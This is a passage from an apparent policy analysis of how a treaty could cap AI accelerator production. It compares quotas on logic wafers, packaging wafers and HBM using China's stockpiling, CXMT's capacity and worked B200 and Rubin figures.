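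Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. CXMT has probably fallen short. At the end of November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

Poor yields would not necessarily hold CXMT back for long, because it processes so many wafers and a government that valued accelerators more than money could accept the waste. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A wafer has room for about 500 DRAM dies of 121 square millimetres, the area of an HBM stack. If CXMT used a tenth of its wafers for HBM, it would have 15 million dies a month, enough for 1.9 million eight-die stacks a month before losses. At a yield of 25 percent, it would finish 5.6 million stacks a year, enough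 for 700,000 accelerators like the 910C.

In 2025 CXMT, China's most promising HBM producer, lacked the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. It had bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected to go on the Entity List, the US register of companies that need a licence for American goods. It was never listed, and the Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that it could still buy American equipment. The United States imposed stricter equipment controls on XMC, a smaller company developing HBM, than on CXMT, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

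Huawei now ships accelerators with its own HBM, but Downing reports that the company has not named the source. The dies could come from a small Chinese production line, from old stocks or from abroad. Although Huawei sells the accelerators openly and analysts study them closely, the public still doesn't know which factory makes their memory. Intelligence agencies may know more, but a treaty would need to list the factory.

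HBM production also involves more companies in China than elsewhere. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own memory. Patel and colleagues report that in China, the packaging contractors JCET and Tongfu are building lines to process CXMT's wafers, making the vertical connections and stacking the dies, and that CXMT is also setting up packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai. A list of Chinese HBM plants would therefore have to include the contractors' plants.

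Less is known about the packaging that joins Ascend dies to their memory. SJ Semiconductor has orders from Huawei, but China's total packaging capacity is unclear. Huawei needed little capacity. At 15 to 30 packages per wafer, its 805,000 accelerators would have required 2,200 to 4,500 packaging wafers a month, or 3 to 6 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. Quality is a bigger problem. TrendForce relays a statement that about 75 percent of 910C processors "have completed" advanced packaging. This probably refers to the yield, which would then be far below TSMC's best. A plant that loses a quarter of its packages wastes a quarter of its HBM, so poor packaging makes a memory shortage worse even when there are enough packaging lines.

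### How a cap would differ from a denial

The restriction kept HBM from Chinese buyers but did not reduce world production. American designers took the memory that China could no longer buy, and the HBM market almost doubled in 2025. A production cap would have to restrain total output, including that of companies that have never faced a limit. China's experience does not show how Nvidia or SK Hynix would respond to a cap.

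China also had no reason to cooperate. It had not agreed to the restriction, received no quota in return and admitted no inspectors. Under an agreed cap, it would have a legal share of production that it could lose if inspectors caught it cheating. But a cap would make uncounted accelerators valuable in every country, so American and Korean companies would also be tempted to cheat, as mostly Chinese companies have been until now.

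CXMT would probably have entered the HBM market even without export controls, though perhaps not with yields of 20 percent. The Chinese government set out to create a complete domestic chip industry in 2014, and CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, while the controls came only in December of that year. CXMT's progress therefore does not prove that limits on HBM lead countries to build their own.

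American policy on finished accelerators changed repeatedly over the same period. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer and approved H200 sales in December. Each change affected how many accelerators Chinese companies wanted to buy from Huawei, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the memory restriction.

The experience with stockpiling carries over most directly to AI chips, because anyone who expects a limit gains by buying early, whether or not their government supports the limit.

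### Declaring opening stocks

Companies would have more warning of a treaty than they had of the HBM restriction. The Congressional Research Service observes that even the ordinary process of writing export controls can reveal upcoming restrictions and give Chinese companies time to stockpile. Negotiations over a production cap would be public and could last for years.

Which stocks escape a cap depends on where inspectors count.

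| Stock held when the cap begins | Quota on HBM, counted at the memory maker | Quota on packaging, counted at the finished package |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | Escape the count | Count when a plant uses them |
| Computing dies | Count only if they need new HBM | Count when a plant uses them |
| Interposers | Count only if they need new HBM | Count when a plant uses them |
| Finished accelerators | Escape the count | Escape the count |

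One advantage of counting packages is that a cap on them also limits the use of stockpiled memory. If the United States had been able to limit the number of Ascends that Chinese plants packaged, the 13 million HBM stacks would have been much less useful to Huawei. With a quota on HBM alone, the treaty has to establish how much memory each country already holds and deduct it from that country's quota.

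A packaging quota would shift the rush before the cap from stockpiling parts to finishing accelerators, since accelerators finished by then would be exempt under either type of quota. Drafters could reduce the incentive to rush by choosing a reference date before the negotiations become public. Any accelerators a country produced after that date beyond its normal rate would count against its first quotas. Under a packaging quota, countries would still need to declare their dies and memory, because a country with large stocks of both could leave the treaty and turn them into accelerators within months.

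To convert a stock of memory into accelerators, inspectors would multiply the number of stacks by the packaging yield and divide by the number of stacks per accelerator. For China's 13 million stacks, the answer varies with the assumptions:

| Accelerator | Stacks each | Packaging yield | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 8 | 100% | 1.6 million |
| Ascend 910C | 8 | 75% | 1.2 million |
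| Ascend 910B | 4 | 100% | 3.25 million |

A 910B has only one computing die, so the last figure is less alarming than it looks. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. At that rate, 1.6 million 910Cs would equal almost a million H100s.

A treaty would have to assess all the parts together. Suppose a country declares 4 million HBM stacks, 1.5 million computing dies and 200,000 interposers, and its accelerator needs eight stacks, two dies and one interposer. The memory is enough for 500,000 accelerators, the dies for 750,000 and the interposers for 200,000. Interposers are the easiest of these parts to make, so the country could add more, and memory would set the limit. At a packaging yield of 90 percent, the stock is therefore worth 450,000 accelerators. If the country's quota is a million accelerators a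 year, the treaty could deduct 150,000 from it in each of the first three years, or inspectors could seal the stock and release it gradually.

Outsiders could not work out such a stock from sales figures, because they do not know the packaging yield. Patel and colleagues estimate that the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 7.9 million stacks. With a yield of 75 percent, Huawei would have used 10.5 million, leaving 2.5 million of the 13 million for other Chinese designers and for storage. With a yield of 90 percent, 4.3 million would be left. The difference of 1.8 million stacks is enough for more than 200,000 Ascend 910Cs.

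Inspectors could compare the HBM stockpile each country declares with the memory makers' sales records for the years before the treaty. Those records will be weakest for memory that passed through resellers, but they are a better source than warehouse searches, which could easily miss a hidden stockpile. A bare HBM stack is 11 millimetres square and less than a millimetre high, so a million of them have a volume of under a tenth of a cubic metre.

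Stockpiles matter less as newer memory gets faster. If most of the 13 million Chinese stacks are HBM2E, which delivers about 0.4 terabytes per second per stack, their combined bandwidth is only about that of 240,000 Nvidia Rubins. A declaration should therefore list the type of memory as well as the number of stacks.

### Building or hiding a plant

Packaging lines are easier to build than logic factories, mainly because they work with much coarser features. The table compares both with HBM factories, using published construction times and the costs of some recent projects.

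| | Leading-edge logic | HBM | CoWoS-type packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest features | Tens of nanometres | Tens of nanometres in the DRAM dies, micrometres in the stack | About half a micrometre to two micrometres |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Standard from 5 nm onwards | Helpful but not essential | Not needed |
| Time to add capacity | 2 to 4 years | Years for a new DRAM factory, less to convert an old one | 7 to 9 months or more for the equipment |
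| Example of cost | $65 billion for TSMC's first three Arizona factories | $3.9 billion for SK Hynix's stacking and packaging plant in Indiana | $2.7 billion for equipment at Intel's plant in Penang |

The costs are only a rough guide, since the plants differ in capacity and the SK Hynix figure doesn't include the factory that makes the DRAM. Building a packaging plant on an empty site can also take years. SK Hynix announced its plant in 2024 and planned to begin production in 2028. TSMC has moved faster by converting existing buildings for packaging, including a former display-panel factory in Tainan that it bought in August 2024.

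A display factory can be used for packaging because packaging tolerates more dust than chip fabrication does. A particle 50 nanometres across can connect two neighbouring wires on a 3 nm processor and ruin it. On an interposer with wires two micrometres apart, the same particle covers a fortieth of the gap. Making DRAM wafers requires air nearly as clean as making logic wafers does, but grinding and stacking them later does not.

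Inspectors' best way to find an undeclared logic factory is to track lithography machines. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, so it could tell inspectors where each one is. Tracking those machines could miss a factory that uses older ones, as SMIC does to make 7 nm dies by printing each layer in several steps. CSIS describes that technique as critical to Huawei's supply. Still, a country that relied on it would get slower chips and lower yields.

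Packaging equipment is much harder to trace. Machines for etching holes, plating copper, grinding wafers and bonding dies all have several suppliers and many ordinary uses. In December 2024, the United States restricted only the more advanced machines for making the vertical connections in HBM, because companies also need such machines for older chips. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT could still buy leading equipment for this step through Japanese suppliers. Newer bonding machines were off limits, but older ones can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. Industry sources also told CSIS that Chinese companies had used networks of shell companies and partners to buy restricted equipment. Inspectors would therefore learn little from a purchase of packaging machines unless they could see where the machines went.

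Huawei's expansion into chipmaking suggests how visible a large programme is. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, going from almost nothing to the world's fourth-largest buyer in two years. Analysts noticed the spending and the huge clean rooms under construction, even though other companies nominally owned many of the factories. They had more trouble proving who controlled the factories than finding them.

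A secret packaging plant could be far smaller. If a country hid a million HBM stacks, they would supply 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. To package those accelerators within a year, at 15 packages per wafer, the plant would need to process about 700 wafers a month, or 1 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025. It could fit in part of an existing electronics factory, and neither its size nor its power use would stand out.

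A hidden packaging plant would be useless without dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which come from large factories that inspectors could watch. If a country declared its opening stocks honestly and inspectors tracked all new HBM, the plant would have no HBM to package. Drafters should therefore put more effort into accounting for memory and dies than into searching for packaging plants.

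HBM production is harder to monitor because it can be split between sites. A DRAM factory is too large to hide, but it can send its wafers elsewhere for stacking, as CXMT does with its contractors. Inspectors who watched only the declared stacking plants would miss an undeclared one. They would also need to identify the wafers carrying HBM dies at the DRAM factory, which they can do from the layout of the dies, and follow those wafers to the plant that stacks them.

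## Writing one quota in three units

A million B200 accelerators require about 58,500 logic wafers, 65,800 packaging wafers and 202 million gigabytes of HBM. A treaty limiting output to the equivalent of a million B200s a year could set its quota in any of these units, and the choice would make no difference while manufacturers kept making the B200. If they switched to Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, the logic-wafer quota would allow 3.9 times as much computing power, the packaging quota 3.4 times and the HBM quota 2.6 times.

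### From a million B200s to three quotas

The B200 has two computing dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and a logic wafer has room for about 60 such dies. Epoch AI estimates that between 40 and 70 percent of the dies work, most likely 60 percent. At 60 percent, a wafer yields 36 working dies, enough for 18 accelerators. If 95 percent of those survive packaging, each logic wafer yields an average of 17.1 finished accelerators, and a million accelerators require about 58,500 wafers.

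The B200's interposer measures up to 2,831 square millimetres, according to 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance*. Sixteen interposers of that size fit on a packaging wafer. At the same 95 percent yield, each wafer gives 15.2 good packages, so the quota is about 65,800 packaging wafers.

Each B200 holds 192 gigabytes of HBM. A million B200s contain 192 million gigabytes, and including the memory lost in failed packages raises the total to 192 million ÷ 0.95, or about 202 million gigabytes. This assumes that inspectors count memory when it leaves the memory maker.

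A million B200s is a small target by current standards. The packaging and HBM quotas equal about a tenth of world supply in 2025, and the logic quota equals 1.5 percent of that year's 3 to 5 nm wafers.

The logic quota depends on both die yield and packaging yield, while the others depend only on packaging yield. The table shows what a million B200s would require under different assumptions. The first row uses the lowest yields in Epoch AI's ranges. The last combines Epoch AI's highest die yield with the 98 percent packaging yield that TSMC reported in 2026.

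| Die yield | Packaging yield | Logic wafers | Packaging wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 128,000 | 96,200 | 295 million GB |
| 60% | 95% | 58,500 | 65,800 | 202 million GB |
| 70% | 98% | 48,600 | 63,800 | 196 million GB |

Suppose negotiators believed the yields in the first row, but the manufacturer achieved those in the last. A quota of 128,000 logic wafers would allow 2.6 million B200s instead of one million. The packaging and HBM quotas would each allow 1.5 million. Manufacturers would therefore gain the most from understating their yields under a logic-wafer quota.

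### Switching to other accelerators

The calculations here use chip speeds for 8-bit operations without sparsity, which doubles advertised speeds by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia (2026) lists 36 quadrillion operations per second for a server with eight B200s, or 4.5 quadrillion per chip. Nvidia advertises 3.958 quadrillion for the H100, but that figure includes sparsity, so the comparable number is 1.979 quadrillion. Rubin reaches 17.5 quadrillion, according to the specifications of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers.

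HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) reports that Rubin, like the B200, has two dies of around 800 square millimetres each, so a logic wafer holds the same number of pairs for both chips. The size of Rubin's interposer is less certain, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* gives it as four reticle fields, or 3,432 square millimetres. A packaging wafer fits 14 interposers of that size if they are about one and a half times as long as they are wide, or 12 if they are square. The calculation uses 14. For the H100 and H200, it uses the A100's figure of 32 interposers per wafer, because the A100 also has one large die and six positions for memory.

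Assuming the same yields for every chip, the units convert into computing speed as follows. The wafer columns are in quadrillion FLOP/s and the last column is in trillion FLOP/s.

| Accelerator | Speed per logic wafer | Speed per packaging wafer | Speed per gigabyte of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 68 | 60 | 23.5 |
| H200 | 68 | 60 | 13.1 |
| B200 | 77 | 68 | 22.3 |
| B300 | 77 | 68 | 14.8 |
| Rubin | 299 | 233 | 57.7 |

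Multiplying these rates by the three quotas gives the total computing speed each quota would allow if manufacturers made only one type of accelerator. Totals are in billion trillion FLOP/s, with the number of accelerators in brackets.

| Accelerator made | 58,500 logic wafers | 65,800 packaging wafers | 202 million GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4.0 (2.0 million) | 4.0 (2.0 million) | 4.7 (2.4 million) |
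| H200 | 4.0 (2.0 million) | 4.0 (2.0 million) | 2.6 (1.3 million) |
| B200 | 4.5 (1.0 million) | 4.5 (1.0 million) | 4.5 (1.0 million) |
| B300 | 4.5 (1.0 million) | 4.5 (1.0 million) | 3.0 (0.67 million) |
| Rubin | 17.5 (1.0 million) | 15.3 (0.88 million) | 11.7 (0.67 million) |
| Growth from B200 to Rubin | 3.9 times | 3.4 times | 2.6 times |

The logic-wafer quota allows the most growth because Rubin uses no more logic silicon than the B200. But it uses a somewhat larger interposer and 50 percent more memory, so the other two quotas allow less growth.

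The HBM quota is the only one that would let a manufacturer increase its total computing speed by going back to the H100, with a gain of about 6 percent. It is also the only one that penalises memory-heavy chips. A manufacturer that switched from the B200 to the B300 would lose a third of its total 8-bit speed, even though each B300 is as fast as a B200 in that format and better at serving large models.

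The think tank IFP made a similar calculation about US exports, assuming that the supply of HBM3E is fixed, as it would be under a quota. It estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China displace about 75,000 B200s, so the United States loses 1.7 times the computing performance that China gains. The table gives the same ratio, since 4.5 ÷ 2.6 is about 1.7. But if logic wafers were the scarce input, 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B200s and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Counting in HBM instead of logic wafers therefore raises the estimated US loss by about half.

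### How far the result depends on the chips

The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, but it also uses twice as many dies, twice as much space on a packaging wafer and 2.4 times as much memory. Computing speed therefore rose by 14 percent per logic wafer and per packaging wafer, and fell by 5 percent per gigabyte of memory. Those small changes would have suggested that all three units work well. Rubin's improvement, however, came mostly from faster circuits, which none of the units measures. Nobody can tell in advance whether the next generation will improve mainly by using more dies and memory or by having faster circuits.

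The size of Rubin's interposer is the least certain number in the Rubin calculation. If it were 5.5 reticle fields, the largest size TSMC had in production in 2026, only nine interposers would fit on a packaging wafer. The packaging quota would then allow about 560,000 Rubins, with a total speed of 9.8 billion trillion FLOP/s, or 2.2 times that of the million B200s. This is less than the HBM quota allows. The packaging quota is the stricter of the two when fewer than about 11 packages fit on a wafer. The logic-wafer quota would still allow the most growth.

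One forecast gives some support to the lower number. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports Morgan Stanley's forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 packaging wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, or only about nine chips per wafer. But the wafers also cover other Nvidia products, and some of the packages made in 2026 would fail or ship in 2027. The forecast also dates from July 2025, well before Rubin went into production.

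Changing the number format scales the growth in computing power under all three quotas by the same factor. Rubin performs 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and the B200 2.25 quadrillion, so Rubin is only 1.8 times as fast in that format. Switching from the B200 to Rubin would therefore multiply the total computing power allowed by 1.8 under the logic quota, 1.6 under the packaging quota and 1.2 under the HBM quota. The HBM quota, which looks loose when measured in 8-bit operations, therefore looks fairly tight in 16-bit operations.

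The 8-bit comparison is probably closer to how companies will use Rubin. Nvidia projects that training one large model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as B200s, which fits a ratio of 3.9 much better than 1.8. But this is a vendor's projection for a model that suits the chip, and it relies partly on 4-bit training, where Rubin is also 3.9 times as fast.

### Converting or combining the quotas

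Governments could keep a quota in wafers or gigabytes and periodically adjust it by a conversion factor as chips improve. To keep total 8-bit speed equal to that of a million B200s, they would have to limit production to about 257,000 Rubins. The logic quota would fall from 58,500 wafers to 15,000, the packaging quota from 65,800 to 19,300, and the HBM quota from 202 million gigabytes to 78 million.

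A single cut for the whole industry would be unfair to manufacturers still making older chips. A manufacturer limited to 78 million gigabytes could produce only 386,000 B200s, even though the B200 had not become any faster. Using a separate factor for each design avoids this by counting a gigabyte in a Rubin 2.6 times as much as a gigabyte in a B200. The quota then limits FLOP/s in practice, and gigabytes are only the unit used to count it.

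These factors would be worth a lot of money to manufacturers. If governments used 16-bit numbers, the HBM quota for Rubin would be about 171 million gigabytes instead of 78 million. Even the official specifications are open to dispute. Nvidia's server page lists 8-bit speed with sparsity for the B200 and without it for Rubin, so a reader who missed the footnotes would think Rubin was 1.9 times as fast as the B200 instead of 3.9 times. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second on that page and 19.2 on Nvidia's page for the larger rack system. SemiAnalysis earlier gave Rubin's dense 4-bit speed as 33.3 quadrillion FLOP/s, which Nvidia now lists as 35.

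Timing would also cause disputes. If governments revised the factors once a year, a chip released just after a revision could have a favourable factor for almost twelve months. They could instead require a factor for each design before production starts, but any delay in agreeing on one would then delay the product. US officials already face a small version of this problem when they check that H200 exports do not reduce chip capacity for American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests making this check by converting the exported chips into wafers, packaging and memory.

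A treaty could set both a packaging quota and an HBM quota and stop production when manufacturers reach either one. With the numbers in the example, the HBM quota would limit production of the B300 and Rubin, and the packaging quota would limit production of the H100. Manufacturers could then no longer gain by going back to accelerators with less memory.

The second quota matters more for new designs. If Nvidia made a Rubin with half the memory, the HBM quota alone would allow 1.33 million of them, with a total speed of 23.3 billion trillion FLOP/s. Adding a packaging quota would hold output to about 880,000, or somewhat more if the interposer became smaller. Having both quotas would also protect against a wrong guess about the interposer's size, because the tighter limit applies whatever the true size is. But even with both, computing power would more than double when Rubin replaced the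 B200.

Separate quotas for packaging and memory would also leave manufacturers with allowances they could not use. A company that made only B300s would use up its memory quota with a third of its packaging quota left, and it would want to sell the rest. If the treaty allowed such trades, it would need a market in both allowances. If it did not, companies would redesign their chips to use up both quotas at the same time. Governments would also disagree about how to balance the two quotas, since a tight HBM quota reduces sales for South Korean memory makers and a tight packaging quota reduces sales for TSMC.

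**Finished packages, checked against other records.** The treaty could limit the number of working accelerators and check the declared number against packaging and memory records. Because this quota doesn't depend on yield, the large differences in the yield table would affect only the check, not how much a country may produce. A million B200s should account for about 8.4 million HBM stacks, including those lost in failed packages. If memory makers had shipped 9 million and the packaging plants could not show the rest in stock, the missing stacks would be enough for almost 70,000 more accelerators.

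An unweighted count of packages is as loose as a quota on logic wafers, because manufacturers could replace a million B200s with a million faster Rubins. Larger packages would loosen it further. Tom's Hardware describes a future package with 24 stacked compute chiplets. If each chiplet were only as fast as one of Rubin's two dies, the package would be as fast as 47 B200s but still count as one package.

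Each package should therefore count in proportion to its computing speed, which brings back the dispute over number formats. Inspectors would also have to decide which speed to use when a manufacturer sells the same silicon as several products. A company could register an accelerator with a third of its cores switched off and turn them on after inspectors had counted it. Inspectors could assume that every core works, but manufacturers would object, often correctly, that the disabled cores are faulty. A fair rule would accept the lower speed only if the manufacturer had permanently disabled the cores and a laboratory had confirmed it.

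Weighting finished packages by speed is probably better than using a conversion factor, because it leads to the same disputes except those about yields.

### Effects on other products

A quota on logic wafers would interfere most with products unrelated to AI. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four largest AI chip designers combined. AI's share is growing, and TrendForce puts it at 36 percent of 3 nm capacity in 2026. But a treaty would still have to separate accelerators from a very large number of phone and computer chips.

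Small mistakes in sorting logic wafers would have large effects. In 2025, about 3.4 million of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers went to customers other than the four AI designers. If 1 percent of those wafers secretly carried B200 dies, they would supply 585,000 accelerators, more than half the quota in the example. By comparison, 1 percent of the packaging that the four designers did not use would be enough for about 13,000 accelerators, and 1 percent of the remaining HBM would be enough for about 10,000. Inspectors could still catch the logic-wafer fraud at later stages of production if the treaty covered those stages.

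An HBM quota would help most buyers of memory. Each gigabyte of HBM takes up capacity that could make three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Cutting HBM output from about 2 billion gigabytes in 2025 to the 202 million in the example would free enough capacity to make about 5.4 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for phones, computers and servers. That is more than an eighth of the world's forecast DRAM capacity for 2026. Memory makers might not lose much at first, since ordinary DRAM was about as profitable as HBM in 2026, but the extra supply would lower its price.

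Scientific computing would be worse off. Simulations of weather, molecules or nuclear physics often spend more time moving data than calculating, and Nvidia describes memory bandwidth as crucial for such work. Research institutes, which have less money than AI companies, would have to compete with them for a limited amount of HBM.

It would be hard to exempt them by chip type. Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers and AI does not, but some AI chips are also fast in that format. The B200 can do 37 trillion 64-bit operations per second and Rubin 33 trillion, so an exemption based on 64-bit speed could cover both, and exempting Rubin would defeat the cap. The B300, at about 1.25 trillion, would not qualify. Governments could instead reserve part of the quota for named supercomputers. One with 40,000 B200s would need about 8 million gigabytes of HBM, or 4 percent of the HBM quota in the example,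 and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used it to train AI models.

A packaging quota would also cover networking chips, some server processors and a few products unrelated to AI data centres. In Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast, Nvidia orders about 80,000 packaging wafers from Amkor and ASE to help meet demand for several product lines, including its Vera server processor and automotive chips. Those orders exceed the entire packaging quota in the example.

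Networking chips are the largest worry because data centres cannot use thousands of accelerators together without them. Broadcom told investors that networking would rise from about a third of its AI revenue to 40 percent in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If switches counted towards the quota, each would replace an accelerator of the same size, so companies would have to choose between more accelerators and better connections. This would slow AI computing somewhat, as a cap is meant to do. Counting switches would be harder to justify for a telephone company that needed the same ones for ordinary internet traffic.

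### The case for logic wafers

Every accelerator needs a computing die, including those that use neither CoWoS nor HBM. A quota on CoWoS or HBM would miss chips such as the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in 2025 and which uses GDDR7 memory. SemiAnalysis lists its 4-bit speed as 20 quadrillion FLOP/s without sparsity, 60 percent of the 33.3 quadrillion it gives for a full Rubin. A quota on logic wafers would count the CPX but not discourage it. The CPX has one computing die and the Rubin has two, so if all the dies are the same size, a wafer of CPX chips provides about 20 percent more 4-bit speed than a wafer of Rubins.

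Logic wafers also come from the factories that are slowest to build and hardest to copy. This is a strong reason to count them if the cap has to last, because engineers will keep finding new ways to package chips and supply them with memory, but large computing dies will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

The argument is weaker for older processes. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese foundry SMIC to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, without extreme ultraviolet machines. They calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. A quota on 3 to 5 nm wafers would miss the 7 nm ones. Including them would add another large group of unrelated chips. The treaty would also need a conversion factor from the start, because a 7 nm wafer provides much less computing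 power than a 3 nm one.

Drafters would also have to decide when a wafer counts. Patel and colleagues described in 2023 how TSMC stores nearly finished wafers for its customers in a "die bank" and completes them when needed. Nvidia used it to order H100 wafers well before there was enough packaging capacity for them. If a quota counted only finished wafers, a company could fill the die bank outside the quota and complete many wafers within weeks of leaving the agreement. Counting wafers when they enter the factory prevents this, but it also counts dies that later turn out to be faulty.

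A logic-wafer quota could supplement an HBM quota. In the example, the HBM quota would hold Rubin production to 670,000, and the logic quota would limit how many chips with other memory manufacturers could make from the spare wafers. The 670,000 Rubins would use about 39,000 of the 58,500 logic wafers. The remaining 19,500 would be enough for another 670,000 chips like the CPX, which would add 60 percent to the Rubins' total 4-bit speed. To prevent that, the treaty would have to lower the logic quota to what the permitted Rubins need and revise it whenever the mix of chips changed.
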